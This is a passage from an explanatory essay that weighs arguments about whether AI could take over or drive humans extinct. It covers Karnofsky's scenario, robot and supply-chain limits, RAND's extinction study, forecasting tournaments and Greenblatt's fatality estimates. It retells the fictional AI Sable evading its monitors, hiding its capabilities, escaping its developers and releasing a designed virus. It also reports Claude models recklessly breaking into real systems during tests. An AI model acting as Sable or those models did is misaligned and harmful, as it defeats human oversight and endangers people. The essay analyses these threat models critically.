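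An obvious objection is that people could switch off the servers. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects a large population of them to find somewhere safe before anyone realised what was happening. Another objection is that different companies and countries would have their own AIs, which could defend us. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs cooperate against people. That is true, but he assumes this cooperation so that he can ask what would happen next. If many of the AIs stayed loyal, the 300 million would be divided between the two sides.

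By "defeat" he means that we could all be "killed, enslaved or forcibly contained", so his argument is more about takeover than extinction. Hacking alone might cause terrible shortages, but the AIs would probably still need disease, robots or some other weapon to kill everyone.

AI models have now done the kind of hacking his story describes. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup mistake had given the models internet access. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

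So current models can break into real systems, and may do so when nobody wants them to. But in these four cases the models were pursuing tasks that people had given them, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. That is very different from Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs have to conceal a shared plan for months or years.

### Robots, and who keeps the lights on

AI Impacts points out that if everyone dropped dead in the same second, as Yudkowsky imagines, the AI would probably not survive either. As Archer notes, it would lose the workers who maintain its power supply. Its specialised chips also last only about five to seven years, and replacing them involves one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Much of the necessary knowledge is in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job. An AI with long-term goals would be risking all of those goals on its ability to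 do this work without having practised it.

The natural reply is that the AI would wait until machines could do the work. AI Impacts answers that the AI would need to test its skills first, and that people would notice an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one lying about its goals. But an AI running a factory might not seem suspicious. Companies want to automate factories and power stations to save money, so the AI might only have to help them.

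An AI might not have to replace everything at once. If chips last for five years, an AI with a warehouse full of spares would have several years to learn how to make more, though electricity is a more urgent problem. AI Impacts also admits that the objection doesn't apply to an AI that doesn't care about surviving, although such an AI would have less reason to seize power.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about how long an AI would have to wait before it could do without people. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, thinks AI will more likely than not be able to maintain and expand itself without people within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, puts the chance of this within twenty years below 10%, and his median estimate is fifty years.

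Lee thinks robot bodies are far from good enough. Human hands are very sensitive and heal when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is useless for most jobs. He also thinks that even working robots spread slowly. Around 2020 he visited a company whose delivery robots seemed ready for wide use, but six years later they still weren't widespread. Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their software than their hardware. She expects AI to learn factory work, partly because there is so much money in it, and to work out unfamiliar jobs by trial and error.

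In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. That is impressive for a model that wasn't built for robots, and it supports Cotra's hope that general intelligence will carry over to physical work. But real robots wear out, which simulated ones don't, and a 39% failure rate is too high to run a chip factory.

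Even with good robots, expanding industry would take time. In 2022, American manufacturing produced about half as much value as its buildings and equipment were worth. If all of that output went into more factories and machines, manufacturing capacity would double in about two years. A thousandfold increase would take ten doublings, or about twenty years. AI might speed this up a lot by running factories better or inventing better machines, but it would have to start from the factories we have.

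An AI may also not need full independence. Cotra and Lee both expect a stage when people with cameras and earpieces could do the remaining physical work under an AI's direction. Cotra guesses that keeping today's AIs going takes tens of millions of people. She thinks the number could eventually fall to thousands, which Lee finds implausible. The number matters because an AI might bribe or coerce a few thousand people, but could hardly do the same to tens of millions without anyone finding out.

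The supply-chain objection is therefore a strong argument against sudden extinction in the near future, but it weakens as machines take over more jobs.

### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* combines these routes in a story told in chapters 7 to 9. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic tests its new AI, Sable, by running it overnight on 200,000 chips to solve mathematical problems. Sable thinks in strings of numbers rather than words, and during the night its thinking changes so much that the company's alarms no longer detect dangerous thoughts. Sable realises that it could achieve more if it were free, and it arranges its work so that the next round of training will make later copies follow its plan.

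Sable also takes care not to look too capable. In a passage from the book, quoted in AI in Context's video retelling, Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, but chooses not to because that "would earn Sable more attention than it wants".

Once companies start using Sable, its copies steal its files and run one copy where nobody is watching. They earn and steal money, befriend lonely people, promote robotics and sabotage rival AI companies. Somebody could still build a competitor, so Sable has a specialised version of itself design a virus, which escapes from a laboratory. The infection seems like a mild cold, but about a month later it causes cancer. Each patient needs an individual treatment, which a smaller AI related to Sable can design, and soon all the world's AI chips are being used to find cures. Within six months a tenth of the population is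 dead, and people welcome robots to replace the missing workers.

Sable does not understand itself well enough to become superintelligent until three years after the overnight test. It then develops nanotechnology in about a week. The remaining people die, either because Sable kills them deliberately or because its power plants boil the oceans.

This is a much better story than the one about diamondoid bacteria. Sable doesn't kill its suppliers until it has replaced them, and it uses the virus to make people depend on it. Nanotechnology arrives only after humanity has lost, so Sable would still be in charge if the technology took ten years instead of a week, or proved impossible.

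The geneticist Preston Estep criticizes the story with the phrase "then a miracle occurs", which a scientist in a Sidney Harris cartoon has written in the middle of a proof. The virus is a good candidate for the miracle. It has to spread everywhere, stay mild for a month, and then cause diseases that Sable can treat just well enough to keep the right people alive. Pinker would want to know how Sable tested it. Sable does get access to laboratories by bribing researchers and funding foreign ones, but such a test needs patients, and the story doesn't explain how Sable could be so sure of the result. Sable's long run of undetected crimes is another candidate for the miracle. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains more generally that the book has "examples that don’t quite make sense" and premises that it doesn't fully explain.

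### Does more detail make a story more likely?

Yudkowsky and Soares would not be very troubled if the virus turned out to be impossible. In *Resources for Part II*, they say that the scenario "isn't a prediction", and correctly point out that it takes only a few choices to make any particular path very unlikely.

Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones did. The chance of the whole story is:

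0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.33

With ten such steps it falls to 11%. Detail often makes a story more convincing because we can picture it, but each extra detail is one more thing that could turn out differently. In the book, neighbours playing bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult help the virus to escape, which makes the scene more vivid but the exact story less likely.

An objector who has found a weak step may therefore have refuted the story without making the ending much less likely. Suppose there are four separate routes to extinction, each with a 10% chance of working, and that whether one works has nothing to do with whether the others do. The chance that at least one works is:

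1 − 0.9^4 = 0.34

If somebody then proves nanotechnology impossible, three routes are left and the chance falls only to 27%. So people who fear extinction are often unmoved when a critic refutes their example.

But the routes aren't really separate. Most of them require an AI to hide its plans for a long time, and both nanotechnology and engineered disease require it to do difficult experimental science quickly. Suppose all four routes depend on one doubtful premise, which has a 30% chance of being true. If it is true, each route has a one-in-three chance of working, so each still has a 10% chance overall. The chance that at least one works is now:

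0.3 × (1 − (2/3)^4) = 0.24

That is 24%, not 34%. Even a hundred more routes that rely on the same premise could not raise the total above 30%, the chance that the premise is true. If that chance were only 12%, the total could not exceed 12%.

These sums also assume that the AI can tell which route will work, or can try another if the first fails. A failed attempt might alert everyone and get the AI shut down. Critics would make a stronger case by attacking what the stories have in common, especially long concealment and fast experiments, than by looking for the silliest detail in each.

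## Are humans too numerous and too spread out to be wiped out?

An AI could carry out one of these plans and still leave survivors in the Sahara, in the Arctic or on remote islands. In May 2025 three RAND researchers, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill everyone. Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he and his colleagues were sceptical of a statement, signed by hundreds of AI researchers in 2023, that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

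Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat". To test it, they tried to describe one. They took nuclear war, disease and climate change, which many people already see as threats to human survival, and worked out how an AI might use each to kill everybody. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction. They asked only whether an AI could kill us, not whether it would want to.

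### What RAND found

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched them all, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. There aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs did. A smaller disaster could still starve humanity, which depends on farming, but people can store food, fish and move, so Vermeer's "probably" seems fair.

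Disease came closer to killing everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill all but one person in 1.6 million. The team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality.

Infecting everyone is harder than killing those who fall ill. If a disease killed everybody who caught it, but one person in a thousand never caught it, 8 million people would survive, ten times as many as in Vermeer's example. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them some other way. The RAND team couldn't determine whether this was a likely route to extinction but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to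 The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which reprints passages from the study.

Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, and factories can make them in bulk. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. Living somewhere remote wouldn't protect anyone, since everyone shares the same atmosphere.

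The team decided that an AI would need four things to succeed by any of these routes:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the relevant physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

Concealment matters because these plans would unfold slowly, giving people who noticed time to respond. An AI would have to make and store the gases before releasing them, and after a pandemic it would still have to track down the survivors. Current AI doesn't seem close to meeting these requirements. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems can't make humanity lose control, and that to do so they would have to get much better at hiding their actions and gaining access to real-world systems, among other things.

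Vermeer and his colleagues did not confirm their hypothesis. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons and couldn't decide whether it could do so with disease. They called the greenhouse-gas scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though they were unsure what AI would contribute to it. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but studying three could never have confirmed it, because all the others would remain untested. The team also acknowledged that an attacker might combine methods, for instance by firing nuclear weapons at population centres that a pandemic had spared.

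Some of the coverage was more reassuring. The full headline of ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* includes the words "AI probably won't kill us all", and the summary beneath it lists climate change as an unlikely route to extinction, although the RAND team had found a way to make the planet uninhabitable by heating it. Vermeer's own article partly explains this. According to its subheading, "a little math" shows that extinction "wouldn't be that easy", but near the end he writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill us all.

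### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns the public about threats to human survival, replied in June 2025 with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objects that RAND considered only three tools and gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to them, which is the same argument as the chess reply.

The Observatory's other objection is that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. The deaths came to:

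1,150 / 9,000,000 = 0.013% of the population

The Observatory rounds this to 0.01%. It argues that an AI could likewise take control by showing its strength and disabling enough of our ability to resist, and could then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

If the Rotterdam ratio held for the whole world, about a million deaths would be enough to make humanity surrender. But Covid-19 killed at least seven million people without leading to any surrender. The Dutch gave in because a German army had been fighting its way into the country for days and could have bombed other cities too. Germany then had soldiers, police and officials to run the occupation. An AI would need robots or obedient people to do the same. It would also have to hide any plan to kill everyone, because people who expect to die anyway have little reason to stop fighting.

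The German occupation of the Netherlands supports the Observatory's argument better than the Dutch surrender does. With the help of population records and local officials, the occupiers murdered about three quarters of the Jews in the country, which they could not have done from the air. Even so, some people survived in hiding, and the occupation ended after five years because Germany's enemies were still fighting elsewhere. An AI would have unlimited time to find survivors only if it won everywhere.

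A commenter complained that the Observatory still hadn't named a method, and thought it had unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied extinction and losing control doesn't make it any easier to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. Someone replied that whoever controls a population can order one part of it to kill another, or get a few people to build weapons by giving them a false reason, and that an AI in control would be in no hurry.

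The commenter is right that "the AI takes control" is not a mechanism. Somebody who wants to know how AI would kill everyone can reasonably ask how it would get control, and the Observatory offers only brief suggestions, such as manipulating the media or stealing money to hire people. But if an AI did have control, the survivor arithmetic would change. RAND's 800,000 are the people left after a single disaster. An AI in control could keep going. Suppose it made the population shrink by 10% a year, even after births. The number of people left after t years would be:

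8,000,000,000 × 0.9^t

If a population of 8 billion shrank by 10% a year, it would fall below one person after about 217 years. If it halved every year, that would take 33 years. The last people would be harder to find than the first, so a constant rate understates the time needed, but large numbers don't offer much protection against an AI that can take centuries. Like the fictional AI Sable, it could also keep its human maintainers alive until it had replaced them.

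A slow threat gives people time to respond only if they notice it. Moon, who co-wrote the extinction study, has since worked with another RAND researcher, Benjamin Boudreaux, on how AI could wear away people's ability to make their own choices. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux warns that there might be no "clear, dramatic moment" when we lose that ability. The loss could feel like a convenience, as AI gradually came to shape all the options people choose from. Nobody dies in this account, but it shows how control could pass to AI without anything like the bombing of Rotterdam.

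### What forecasters said about the last survivors

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The tournament counted a fall to fewer than 5,000 people as extinction.

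Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the difficulty of killing everyone was one of the main arguments for low forecasts. The argument was that millions of people live in very remote places, and an AI would have little incentive to go to the great effort of killing them. One team pointed to the two million people in the Sahara and the roughly ten thousand in uncontacted tribes. Another said nobody would expect a hostile AI to exterminate the world's raccoons, which pose no threat to it, and thought the same applied to people living tribal lives in places like Papua New Guinea. Forecasters on the other side answered that an AI could invent technologies nobody has thought of, and might need to succeed only once.

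The median forecasts for 2100 give a rough idea of how much weight these arguments carried:

| Cause and forecasters | Kills over 10% of people within five years | Leaves fewer than 5,000 people | Second figure as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, according to AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI, according to superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons, according to superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
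| Engineered pathogens, according to superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

The last column is approximate, because it divides one question's median answer by another's, and because a slow extinction wouldn't have to kill 10% of people within any five years. Still, the difference between AI and the other causes is large. Even the superforecasters, the more sceptical group, thought extinction from AI was nearly a fifth as likely as a catastrophe from AI, compared with about a fiftieth for nuclear weapons. They seem to have thought that isolated people would probably survive, but that AI was much more likely than a bomb or a plague to reach them, plausibly because an AI can return to kill survivors.

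These forecasts are more than four years old, and they closed a month before ChatGPT appeared. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) checked 38 short-term predictions and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. That finding is more relevant to when AI might become dangerous than to how hard it would be to kill the last survivors, but timing also affects the extinction forecasts. When forecasters in a post-tournament survey assumed that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%.

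A follow-up in April and May 2023 brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that after eight weeks the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics 0.12%. One of the main disagreements was whether killing all living humans would remain difficult for an advanced AI. When the question covered the next thousand years and included very low well-being or major falls in population as well as extinction, the groups were much closer, with the worried group at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

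The broader list of outcomes must explain some of that agreement, but the longer period probably mattered too. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Many of the sceptics apparently thought people would lose control, but much later.

Newer forecasts mostly concern mass death rather than extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 2% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill over 10% of people by 2100 if AI progresses slowly, and a 10% chance if it progresses rapidly. If the 2022 ratios still hold, which nobody knows, extinction is several times less likely than that.

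### Would an AI in control kill everyone?

The raccoon argument assumes that remote people would die only if an AI went looking for them, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect us to die as a side effect. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they write that the most likely outcome is an AI that "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end", killing humanity in the process. Vermeer says that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident, but he and they are considering different situations. RAND's scenarios begin while people are still in charge and could stop a dangerous industry, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe a world in which nobody can.

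*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, on the explainer site AISafety.info, describes how an AI with uncontested control could keep expanding its industry until it covered the land with power plants and data centres, scorched the surface with waste heat, or took the planet apart for materials.

A rough calculation shows how waste heat could do it. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Twelve or thirteen doublings of our power use would therefore match the sun. The heat a planet gives off rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, so to get rid of twice as much heat the Earth would have to warm by a factor of:

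2^(1/4) = 1.19

If industry released as much heat as the Earth absorbs from sunlight, the average surface temperature would rise from 15°C to roughly 70°C, assuming nothing else about the atmosphere changed. That would kill even uncontacted tribes without anyone having to find them. Power use would reach this level in about 25 years if it doubled every two years, which is about as fast as American manufacturing could double by reinvesting all its output. The energy would have to come from something like fusion or from sunlight collected in space, because solar panels on the ground mostly capture light that would have warmed the Earth anyway.

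This could kill everyone, but only after the AI has won, and only if the AI wants to keep growing and has no reason to spare us. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubts the last condition. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he agrees that an AI with total power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone. But he thinks that saving them would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared about people very slightly might therefore keep them alive, perhaps in a shelter while it boiled the oceans. It might care because of its training, or because it expected to meet aliens who would reward it for sparing us.

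Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, the chance of extinction within 300 years is about 25%. Industrial growth accounts for 15 percentage points of this. Most of the rest comes from AIs that kill people to win or keep power, and from AIs that actively want people dead. If humanity doesn't go extinct, he expects about 35% of people to die anyway, so the expected share of people killed is:

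0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

He warns that these are low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the result depends heavily on his guess that an AI is about 85% likely to care at least slightly. One commenter who found the reasoning sensible put this at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction the likely outcome. The commenter thought that developers who could make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover too, and that a botched attempt might produce an AI that prefers crude simulated humans who praise it all day. Even if keeping humans alive took only a billionth of everything an AI could reach, that might still be a whole galaxy, which is a lot to give up for a slight preference.

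Others also expect many survivors. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* thinks a takeover could well kill billions, but that "it's more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Yudkowsky and Soares consider survival possible but unlikely. They compare their warning to shouting at a friend who is about to drink poison that it will kill them, even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend but leave them paralysed.

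In Greenblatt's account, people survive because the AI chooses to spare them, and living on a remote island makes little difference. He would do much the same about the risk of a takeover whether its chance of ending in extinction was 10% or 90%, because any survivors would have lost control of their future.
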